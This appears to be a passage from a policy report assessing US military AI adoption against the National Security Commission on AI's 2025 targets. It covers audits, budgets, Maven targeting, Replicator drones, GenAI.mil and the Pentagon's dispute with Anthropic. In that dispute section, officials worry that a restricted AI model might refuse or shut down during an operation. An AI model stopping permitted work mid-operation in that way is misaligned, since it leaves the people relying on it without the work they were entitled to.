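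The Commission addressed part of this. It wanted talks with China and Russia about how AI might worsen a crisis, shared standards for testing autonomous weapons, and a pledge from all three countries that only people could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It considered a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons neither feasible nor in America's interest, and argued that properly tested ones could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorized their use. It also opposed a complete break with China. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported that the Commission thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology. These measures might make a race less dangerous, but they would not slow the race itself, which was what Wareham had complained about.

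The Commission also saw a risk that soldiers would get AI before anyone had tested it properly, and quoted the basketball coach John Wooden's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". It warned that if AI systems often failed, operators would stop using them and Congress would stop paying for them. Its own evidence suggested that testing methods lagged far behind. A survey cited in the draft had found that only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems from attack, and by one estimate less than 1 percent of spending on AI research went to security. The Commission listed a common framework for testing AI among the things that research still had to produce. Yet it wanted AI in use throughout the armed forces within five years, and it set no separate deadline for the testing to be ready.

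## Audits and budgets: were the foundations in place by 2025?

On the most generous reading, the Commission's deadline was December 31, 2025. Two sets of auditors have examined parts of what it wanted by then: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, and the Defense Department's own Inspector General, whose reports are labeled "DoD" or, since the Department took its second name, "DoW". Neither assessed the Commission's plan as a whole. Auditors also look for faults, and a missing policy document doesn't prove that soldiers lack working software. But auditors can see internal records and they publish the Department's objections, so their findings are better evidence than officials' speeches.

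### One office, four arrangements

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Department created the Joint AI Center (JAIC) under its chief information officer in June 2018. The center coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and worked on large problems such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the Department to replace it with a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that would report directly to her. This was close to the leadership from the top that the Commission had asked for. The new office started work in February 2022 and also absorbed the Department's chief data officer, a team of programmers and the staff of a data platform called Advana.

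It lasted three and a half years. In August 2025 Steve Feinberg, by then the deputy secretary, made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, a change the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had first led the JAIC, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Feinberg wrote in his memo that the change would speed up adoption by bringing research and deployment closer together. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, made the same argument in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

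Most recently, in November 2026, the Department renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential direction on terminology. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the office's programs will continue as before. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have since urged the office to publish as much as it used to.

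The office spent most of its time under Hicks without a formal charter, though she had wanted one by June 1, 2022. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), based on policy documents and interviews with officials, found that the charter was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the number of offices that had to agree and a shortage of people to handle the paperwork. Both the AI office and the chief information officer's staff said that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the AI office's responsibilities.

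The Inspector General recommended that the office publish a plan for carrying out the Department's 2023 AI strategy and finish its charter and a related instruction. The office neither agreed nor disagreed, but it produced an approved plan, which settled the first recommendation. The charter came out in November 2024, 29 months late, and Feinberg's reorganization nine months later required a revision. In June 2026 the DoW Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) opened a review of AI recommendations that the Department had not carried out, including those from this evaluation.

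### Shared computing and data

The Department made the most progress on cloud computing. In July 2021 it canceled a cloud contract with Microsoft alone, worth up to $10 billion, after a long legal dispute with Amazon. In December 2022 it signed agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total, which let any part of the Department order computing from them. The Commission had proposed a similar arrangement. The agreements made computing easier to buy, but we can't tell from them how many AI teams had enough of it.

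The Joint Common Foundation, the shared workshop for AI developers that Robert Work had compared with the Commission's own idea, did not last. In March 2022, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended a plan for finishing it and bringing in users. The Department moved its main parts into Advana by January 2023, and in September 2025 confirmed that it had stopped supporting the foundation and that people were using alternatives. GAO accepted this and marked its recommendation as implemented. That was reasonable, because the need mattered more than the product, but it means that a recommendation marked "implemented" may concern something that no longer exists.

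Advana therefore came closest to the common infrastructure the Commission had in mind. By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) of data from 437 systems across the Department and other agencies. For the DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), auditors spent July 2024 to November 2025 checking how data entered Advana. They excluded 50 financial systems, which outside accountants examine every year. They tested 20 security controls on the other 387 and examined three systems closely.

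Fifteen of the 20 controls worked, but ten of those 15 only required the office to have written policies and procedures. The five that failed covered practical matters such as user accounts and error handling. Advana had no general check that incoming data were complete and in the right format, and no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the systems. Of the 29 people with special privileges over the connections, 26 had faulty paperwork, in some cases approving access that had expired years before.

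This matters for AI because a program can't distinguish missing data from an absence of problems. If a squadron changed the format of its maintenance files and Advana stopped accepting them, a model that predicts engine failures might treat the squadron's engines as having no faults. Advana produced error messages, but the people in charge of the original system had to sign up to receive them. The auditors found that the owners of at least one system had not been getting them.

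The Department disputed much of this. It thought the owners of each system, not the AI office, should check their data. It was also trying to reduce the number of data-sharing agreements, so that any authorized person could generally use data for any authorized purpose. Here the Department was closer to the Commission than the auditors were, since the Commission had complained that such agreements took months. The Department's refusal to put a warning on Advana that data might be wrong is harder to defend, because it acknowledged in the same reply that its systems contained inaccurate and incomplete data.

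When the Inspector General published the audit in May 2026, ten of its 12 recommendations were unresolved because the Department had rejected them or not fully answered them. The auditors did not test how much of the data was wrong. They found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data, which is a poor sign for a platform that was supposed to support AI throughout the Department.

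The financial side is stronger. In September 2026 the Department announced that the War Data Platform, which grew out of Advana, had received a clean opinion on its financial controls, Newsroom America reported. The opinion does not cover the maintenance, supply and personnel records that most military AI would need.

### The joint command network

The Commission wanted the Department to define the design of a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021. The Department's version, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, also includes allies. In February 2024 Hicks said it had reached a "minimum viable capability", according to GovConWire's *3 Progress Areas as DOD’s CJADC2 Enters 2025*.

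Auditors were less impressed. For GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025), they reviewed plans and budgets and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. They found that six years after the effort began, the Department still had no framework to guide spending on it or measure its progress. The services were building data systems largely on their own. In many operations centers, analysts still read information on one screen and typed it into another system, which the military calls the "swivel chair" method.

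Hicks and the auditors could both have been right, because a limited version can work for some commanders even if nobody has a plan for the rest. But the Commission's 2021 step was about that plan. Nobody was in charge of removing some of the obstacles, either. Officials told GAO that overly strict secrecy rules kept them from sharing data, but they knew of no office working on the problem, and the leaders of the joint effort considered it outside their responsibility.

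GAO recommended a framework, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a proper assessment of the obstacles. The Department agreed with two recommendations and partly agreed with the other. GAO lists all three as open.

The Army has since started building its own new command network, and in 2026 GAO recommended that it prepare a detailed schedule and an estimate of the total cost. The Department agreed, although the Army replied that its schedule was no longer an obstacle. DefenseScoop reported that the Army was seeking nearly $4 billion for the work. The Army requested the money before officials had finished validating the cost estimate, though more money may well bring the network sooner.

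### Counting the AI workforce

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), which drew on strategies, laws and interviews, found that the Department could not identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO cited the Commission's warning about the shortage of talent as a reason for the review.

The Department normally counts specialists by coding their jobs in its personnel databases. It had described a set of AI jobs but had not made anyone responsible for entering the codes or set a date for finishing. It therefore couldn't tell how many more AI specialists it needed or whether a hiring campaign had worked.

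GAO recommended that the Department assign responsibility for the work, set a timetable and make its staffing plans consistent. The Department at first agreed only in part. In August 2024 it promised to code the jobs by September 2026 and to complete related work by the end of March 2027, 15 months after the Commission's deadline. It also said it needed more money. In September 2025 GAO listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed, and had received no further update.

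An organization can have plenty of skilled people without being able to count them, so this doesn't prove that the shortage was as bad as the Commission thought, but other evidence suggests it was. The AI office told the Inspector General that high turnover and understaffing had contributed to the faults in Advana. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the Department as a whole lost about 10 percent of its civilian employees in 2025 and did not consistently study the effects.

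The most recent audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), examined "Responsible AI", the Department's program for making its AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 the AI office had filled only three of the ten jobs authorized for the program, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates the program across the Department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The office said it had been busy with other work, including a set of tools for generative AI, but officials elsewhere told the auditors they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with.

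GAO recommended that the office fix the staffing problem and define the council's duties and how often it should meet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported that the Department accepted both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier AI recommendations, a sign that the auditors doubted the Department would do so on its own.

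These findings concern specialists, but the Commission's definition of readiness was mostly about everyone else. No audit has measured whether ordinary service members have "baseline digital literacy". The nearest figure from the AI office, CDAO, is its 2026 report that a million people had used its GenAI.mil service and entered nearly 40 million prompts. That average of about 40 prompts each shows that people had access to AI and tried it, but not that they could tell a good answer from a bad one.

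### Buying AI

Two of GAO's audits examined whether the Department knew how to buy AI and what AI it already had. For the first, *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), auditors asked 13 companies how they bought AI and compared their answers with the Department's documents. The companies considered matters such as who would own the data. The Department had no general guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any.

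The Department agreed to write guidance, and the Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to follow with their own. By May 2025 the AI office had a draft under internal review. All three services were waiting for the office to act before they updated their guidance, and the Air Force hoped to finish by January 2026. GAO rated the Department's part as partly addressed and left the other three open. This is a small example of why the Commission's schedule was so tight, since a delay in one office also delays everyone who depends on it.

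The March 2022 audit that covered the Joint Common Foundation also examined the Department's list of its AI projects. Auditors reviewed nine strategies and plans and surveyed offices across the Department. They found that the list left out classified work and that the Department had no overall plan for completing the list. The Department agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO has since closed six, including the one on the list. The seventh, on who does what in joint AI work, was still open in August 2025.

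The number of AI projects remains uncertain. The JAIC's April 2021 list had 685 projects. For a later audit, the Defense Department showed GAO a classified list of over 200 "activities", and in February 2026 it reported 378 "use cases". These counts don't show whether military AI grew or shrank, because a project, an activity and a use case are different units. Maven, which finds objects in huge amounts of imagery, might count as one use case, just as a small office tool does. Unlike most federal agencies, the Department does not have to publish a list of its AI uses.

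That later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), covered 13 AI purchases at four agencies, four of them at the Defense Department, and 44 contracts and agreements. The cases were not a representative sample, but they show what buyers had to learn. The officials who started Maven wanted it quickly and wrote no clear requirements, so they could not hold companies to their weekly deliveries. They added performance measures to later contracts. The Army turned down an offer of targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

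Neither the Department nor the other three agencies required officials to record such lessons, so the next buyer might repeat the same mistakes. GAO recommended that the Department require it, and the Department agreed, but the recommendation is too recent to show results.

The Department's record on speed is mixed. It can buy AI quickly through agreements that are exempt from most purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. GAO has warned that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. Major weapons programs, however, have become slower. In 2025 GAO calculated that the Department's largest programs expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version, 18 months more than the year before. Most AI software is not part of these programs, but much of it has to run on the ships, aircraft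 and vehicles they produce.

Broader reforms mostly came in 2025, the deadline year. In March Hegseth told the Department to use a faster procedure for software by default, and in November he announced an overhaul of how it buys weapons. The White House ordered a rewrite of the government's purchasing rules in April, and the Department began issuing its own revised rules in December. These changes go in the direction the Commission wanted, but they came too late to have done much by the end of the year. GAO reported in 2026 that the Department had struggled to carry out similar earlier reforms meant to speed up weapons programs.

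The budget process changed least. A separate commission appointed by Congress to study it reported in March 2024, but at the end of 2025 the Department was still using a version of the old system.

### Spending against the targets

Nobody can say exactly how close defense AI research came to the Commission's target of $8 billion a year, because the Department has no single, consistent total. These are some of the figures in circulation:

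| Amount | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | Fiscal 2023 request | "Core" AI, as reported by DefenseScoop (2023) |
| $1.8 billion | Fiscal 2025 request | What the Department labeled as AI |
| $1.4 billion | Fiscal 2025 request | The joint command network |
| $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 request | Autonomy and autonomous systems, including the purchase of drones |

The $1.8 billion figure is the closest in scope to the $8 billion target, but it is less than a quarter of that amount. Adding the whole command network, much of which is not AI research, raises the total to only $3.2 billion. The $13.4 billion figure is well over the target, but it includes aircraft and boats as well as software, so it is not directly comparable.

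The totals differ for several reasons. The Department's budget request may not match what Congress grants or what the Department spends. Some AI is classified. Much more is a small part of a larger purchase. If the Army buys targeting software along with a combat vehicle, an accountant can record the money under AI, vehicles or both. Running costs are also easy to miss. Army officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing it will need afterward. DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon’s revamped AI strategy* reports GAO's conclusion that neither Congress nor the Department's leaders had complete information on how much AI they were paying for.

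Civilian AI research funding fell so far short of the Commission's target that the choice of definition hardly matters. The Commission's schedule called for $16 billion in non-defense AI research in 2025. Civilian agencies were spending roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the middle of the decade, depending on how much related work is counted. In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer urged Congress to reach the Commission's 2026 target of $32 billion as soon as possible, but Congress did not come close. A large budget law in 2025 contained about $1.7 billion for AI across the government, according to GAO. If all of that had gone to civilian research in a single year, it would have been about 5 percent of the $32 billion target.

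AI advanced quickly anyway. Companies invested more than $250 billion in it in 2024, nearly eight times what the Commission wanted the government to spend on civilian research in 2026. The shortfall in public funding may have hurt university research and fields that companies neglect, but it did not slow AI enough to explain the Department's delays. Those came mostly from problems with data, staffing and procedures, which research grants would not have fixed.

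### What Congress enacted

Congress adopted much of the Commission's advice. The defense act for fiscal 2021 created the steering committee on emerging technology, let the JAIC sign its own contracts, up to $75 million a year, and set up a task force to design a national pool of computing power for AI researchers. The following year's act required the Department to set performance objectives and measures for AI and digital readiness. In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion to strengthen the American semiconductor industry, which the Commission had also urged.

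Legislation was only a first step, however. The JAIC got its contracting power in January 2021 but was no longer a separate office by early 2022. The task force estimated that the computing pool would cost $2.6 billion over six years, but the National Science Foundation began in 2024 with a much smaller pilot that relied on contributions from companies and other agencies. Despite its name, the "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" that Congress created in 2022 is a scholarship program for students at existing colleges, not the school for government technologists that the Commission proposed.

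The requirement for readiness measures shows most clearly how counting enacted recommendations can overstate progress. Congress made the measures a legal duty in December 2021, the Commission's target date for the Department to set its goals. Two and a half years later, the Inspector General found that a working group was still deciding how to measure whether the Department's AI strategy was having any effect.

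### A verdict on each foundation

The verdicts below apply to the end of 2025. "Met" would mean that most of the Department had the foundation and could rely on it, since the Commission wanted AI used throughout the military. "Partly met" means that important pieces were in use but others were missing or unreliable.

| Foundation | Verdict | Evidence that would have earned a better one |
|---|---|---|
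| Shared cloud and data platforms | Partly met | Routine checks on incoming data, and proof that units in every service depended on the platform |
| Joint command network | Missed | One agreed plan for the services, with a way to measure progress |
| AI specialists | Missed | A full count of AI jobs, showing how many were vacant |
| Digital literacy of ordinary service members | Not measurable | A test of what people could do with data and AI, repeated over several years |
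| Faster acquisition, budgeting and oversight | Partly met | Finished guidance on buying AI, and a budget process that could move money to new software within a year |

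## Deployments: what military AI the United States had fielded by 2026

At the end of 2025, most of the foundations the Commission had called for were missing or incomplete. Two months later the United States went to war with Iran, and American commanders used AI to help choose thousands of targets. The military evidently did not need to put its data, staffing and purchasing in order before using AI widely. It is harder to tell whether AI made the military better at its work, because officials mostly publish numbers of users, targets and drones, which measure activity more than results.

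### Maven

Robert Work, later the Commission's vice chair, started Project Maven in April 2017, when he was deputy secretary of defense. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff hired companies to train deep learning networks to mark vehicles, people and buildings in the video, and by the end of the year units in the Middle East were trying out the software. In 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract, and other companies took over the work.

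Administrative trouble of the kind the Commission had described then delayed the project. In October 2022 the Department was dividing the project up, and an official blamed Congress for holding up the transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

Most soldiers now use "Maven" to mean the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It puts information from satellites, drones, radars and other sources on a single map. Image-recognition software marks objects that might be worth attacking, and a person checks each one and decides whether to propose it as a target. The system can then suggest which of the available aircraft or guns could hit it, and a commander decides whether to attack. The system also reduces the "swivel chair" copying that GAO had found.

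Maven spread slowly for years and then very quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said at a conference that about 50,000 people were using it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and he linked the growth to the war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

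In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg also ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, giving it a regular place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened the system to all of its commands and bought many more licenses from October 1, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

People increasingly use Maven for work other than targeting. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Department's AI office, said that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He also said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Using a single system saves people a lot of copying data between systems, but it makes the Department more dependent on one company.

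### Thirteen thousand targets

Stanley's main example of Maven's value was the Iran war. He told the conference that the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, and called this "using AI at scale".

That is good evidence that the military used Maven heavily, but poor evidence of how much difference it made. In the first month of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied aircraft struck about 19,900 aim points without deep learning. One target can contain several aim points, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an air force can clearly strike on a large scale without AI. To credit Maven with part of the 13,000, we would need to know how many targets the same staff could have handled without it, and how many of the targets it helped to find were correctly identified.

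Exercises offer a better comparison. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years working out how to use Maven. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in the corps could do targeting work that had taken a staff of roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion. That would be an enormous saving in staff if it held up in war, but conditions are more favorable in an exercise, and the corps had helped develop the system it was judging.

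The corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then. Even at 60 percent, it could be very useful for searching thousands of images and giving people a list of places to look, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a weapon that attacked without a person checking. A staff that has to get through hundreds of targets a day also has less time to check each one.

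The officials who praised Maven also described what was still missing. Stanley said the military was "really good" at tactical uses but had not connected its data on supplies and purchasing well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. Mazol said a shortage of secure computing was one of the Department's biggest challenges, since it can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. The Department has asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centers under a program called AI Arsenal.

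Striking targets quickly did not settle the conflict either. The Navy was still clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz in August, more than four months after the 38 days ended.

### Replicator

Maven began as a software project, and its makers could add users without building anything new. Replicator tested whether the Department could adopt autonomous machines just as fast. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it on August 28, 2023, with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, in several domains, within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks hoped that large numbers would help offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. She also wanted a quick success to show the rest of the Department how to buy things faster.

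*Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of Replicator by Hicks and Sherman, describes how the initiative's staff tried to save time. Normally a command identifies a need, other offices confirm it one after another, and then a service chooses what to buy. This process can take one to two years. Replicator's staff put the offices on a secure call together and did several of these steps at once. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the initiative was announced, and the first deliveries followed in May 2024. She put the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

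When the deadline passed in August 2025, most of the machines had not been delivered, as far as outsiders can tell. T.S. Allen, who had directed the work until early that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) also gives "only hundreds", citing one former defense official who may well have been Allen, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025).

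Some officials nevertheless described Replicator as a success. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran it, told a House subcommittee that it had made "enormous strides to field multiple thousands" of systems by that summer. Allen himself said "mission accomplished", as Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. But drones still on contract are not yet available for soldiers to use. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025 believing the plan was on schedule, write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by August or, if not, why.

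The shortfall has at least two plausible causes. The Wall Street Journal found software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays, according to a summary by the radio station WJBC. Hicks and Sherman emphasize funding problems. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so the Department had to look for money in accounts set up for other purposes.

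In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet Replicator's schedule "except in very limited circumstances". His forecast had a known deadline, and it appears to have been right. Still, hundreds of drones in two years is quick compared with the Pentagon's major weapons programs.

Replicator was also less autonomous than its announcement suggested. One of the few weapons the Department has named is the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb whose operator picks the target on a screen. The Department hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and control, but the Congressional Research Service thought that true swarms would probably need further advances in AI or communications. So even if every machine had arrived on time, squads would not have had the self-organizing team of drones that the Board proposed in 2016.

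### Cheap drones since Replicator

The Department kept the approach after it stopped publicizing Replicator. Special Operations Command took over the work, and in December 2025 US Central Command announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode.

In November 2026 the Department said that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems that year, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 devices for stopping enemy drones, but only about 1,300 attack drones and 100 unmanned boats and underwater vehicles. These totals do not show how many of the systems use AI. A one-way drone needs little more than an autopilot to fly to coordinates that a person has entered.

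The Department plans a larger purchase, of about 60,000 small drones, from the winners of its latest competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that companies that won the previous round in March were behind on deliveries in August because they could not get enough components.

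Bigger autonomous aircraft take much longer to field. The Air Force is testing two models of unmanned jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and hopes to have 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The 2032 target is 16 years after the Board's study. An unmanned fighter needs engines, runways, maintenance crews and years of flight tests, none of which improve as fast as AI.

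### What Ukraine did under pressure

Ukraine shows how much faster a country can adopt drones when it has to. It made roughly two million in 2024 and was on course for nearly three million in 2025, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's testimony. The US Defense Department planned to buy about 4,000 in 2025, fewer than the roughly 5,500 Ukraine made per day in 2024.

The comparison is a little unfair. Most Ukrainian drones are small and cheap, and they fly a few miles to the front line and don't come back, while American forces in the Pacific would need to cover hundreds of miles of ocean. The United States was also at peace for most of the period. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

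AI spread much more slowly than drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group in Washington, reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, equal to around half a percent of its drone production. People flew nearly all the rest by remote control.

Most of the AI drones did not choose their own targets, either. Typically a pilot flies the drone toward a vehicle and selects it on the screen. Software then keeps the vehicle in the camera's view and steers the drone for the last few hundred yards, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Other programs compare the ground below with stored images so that a drone can find its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

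Bondar was told that guidance of this kind could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Nobody ran a controlled trial, and makers of such software have reason to be optimistic. Still, the estimate compares results with and without AI, which American officials rarely do for Maven. If the true gain is even half as large, it is striking that so few drones had the software in the third year of a desperate war. Wartime pressure speeds adoption a great deal, but factories still have to add the chips and cameras, and soldiers have to learn to trust the guidance.

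### Chatbots for three million people

The Department adopted general-purpose language models faster than it adopted any weapon. In 2025 it made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use Google's Gemini.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" military. It set up seven leading projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for planning battles, and GenAI.mil. Hegseth also told officials to start using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The Commission had wanted the Department to move quickly without rushing. Hegseth put more weight on speed, arguing that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that doesn't always do what people intend.

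The Department has sometimes been slower to add models to its own website. In December 2025 officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon join Gemini there, but they arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials had cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified material. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and its suggested uses include filling in travel forms.

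GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June and almost 1.7 million by early July. In September, more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of those with access. Few new tools spread this far through such a large organization in nine months. It probably spread so quickly mainly because the companies had already built the product and many employees had already used something like it at home.

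It is much less clear what the Department has gained. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This may free people for more important work, but it may also give Congress longer reports with more mistakes. The number of users would be the same either way. The Department could find out by giving the same tasks to similar offices with and without AI and comparing their speed and errors.

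In October the Pentagon began a pilot program that uses AI to help manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Mistakes in this less routine work could be more serious than mistakes in a travel form, because wrongly marking a secret document as safe to release could do lasting damage.

### The dispute with Anthropic

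Claude, Anthropic's model, never joined GenAI.mil. Anthropic was willing to sell it for most military purposes, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted to be able to use AI for anything lawful. These were the main steps, most of which come from the summary of a court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

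| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth tells the Department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such terms |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth declares the use of Claude a "supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The Department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
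| August | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one of two legal designations |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Both sides based part of their case on AI being unreliable. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. The appeals court's majority found that concern reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). JASON's worry about the "ilities" covers both failures, since a weapon that attacks the wrong thing and one that stops working when needed are both unreliable.

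The San Francisco judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but the Washington court rejected that claim. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that that ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

Whoever wins, the dispute has already affected adoption. The Department lost the use of one of its four chosen suppliers, and its staff had to spend time removing software they had only recently installed. Google's departure from Maven in 2018 was an early sign of the same problem. When the best technology is commercial, the companies that own it can set conditions or withdraw, and the military must accept their terms or do without the technology.

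### China

The Commission was chiefly worried about the United States falling behind China. Assessing that worry requires comparing the American record with China's, which is mostly hidden.

China has a clear lead in small commercial drones. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the market, including many of the components, which left American buyers trying to avoid Chinese suppliers. With that industry behind it, China's army could probably mass-produce cheap drones faster than the United States could, but that doesn't mean its drones have better AI.

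Contracts provide some evidence about the Chinese military's AI software. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the Pentagon. The center later found nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. These records show what the military ordered, but not whether the products worked or whether ordinary units use them. Nor does the September 2025 parade in Beijing, where China displayed unmanned jets and large underwater drones, show whether those systems work or are in regular use.

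China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of Maven's use against Iran. In 2021 Work thought China was slightly ahead in putting AI applications into use. Nobody can say with confidence from public evidence whether that was true of the two armed forces then, or whether it is true now.

### Which panel's picture fits

The Board expected commercial technology to lead, and it did. Palantir, Google and OpenAI make the AI that most American service members now use. But the Board also thought commanders would need machines to be transparent before trusting them. The Department has spread AI widely without that transparency by having a person decide whether to act on the software's output. This works as long as that person has the time and knowledge to disagree with the output.

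That arrangement is closer to what JASON recommended, which was AI that helps people do their work. The Commission also expected AI mostly to assist people for the foreseeable future. Of all the panels' expectations, this one best matches what had happened by the end of 2026. Analysts still check Maven's suggestions, pilots still choose the targets of most drones, and officials remain responsible for the reports that GenAI.mil drafts.

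The Commission's picture of AI in every part of the military was wrong for 2025 but looks much more accurate a year later. When its deadline passed, GenAI.mil was about three weeks old, and Maven had roughly 50,000 users in a department of nearly three million people. By the following September, most of the workforce was using a chatbot in a given week. But the Commission had asked for AI throughout "training, exercises, and operations", along with people who understood it, and widespread chatbot use is only weak evidence of either.

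The sequence of events also casts some doubt on the Commission's plan, which had called the foundations prerequisites. The fastest growth came while they were still unfinished, after companies offered a ready-to-use product and a war gave commanders a reason to want one. The foundations seem to matter more for what comes next. Maven's users could find targets in Iran with the data they had, but Stanley and Mazol could not plan the supplies for a six-month war, or train new models on secret data, without the connected records and secure computing that the Commission had wanted by 2025.

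## Membership and briefing lists: whom the panels heard

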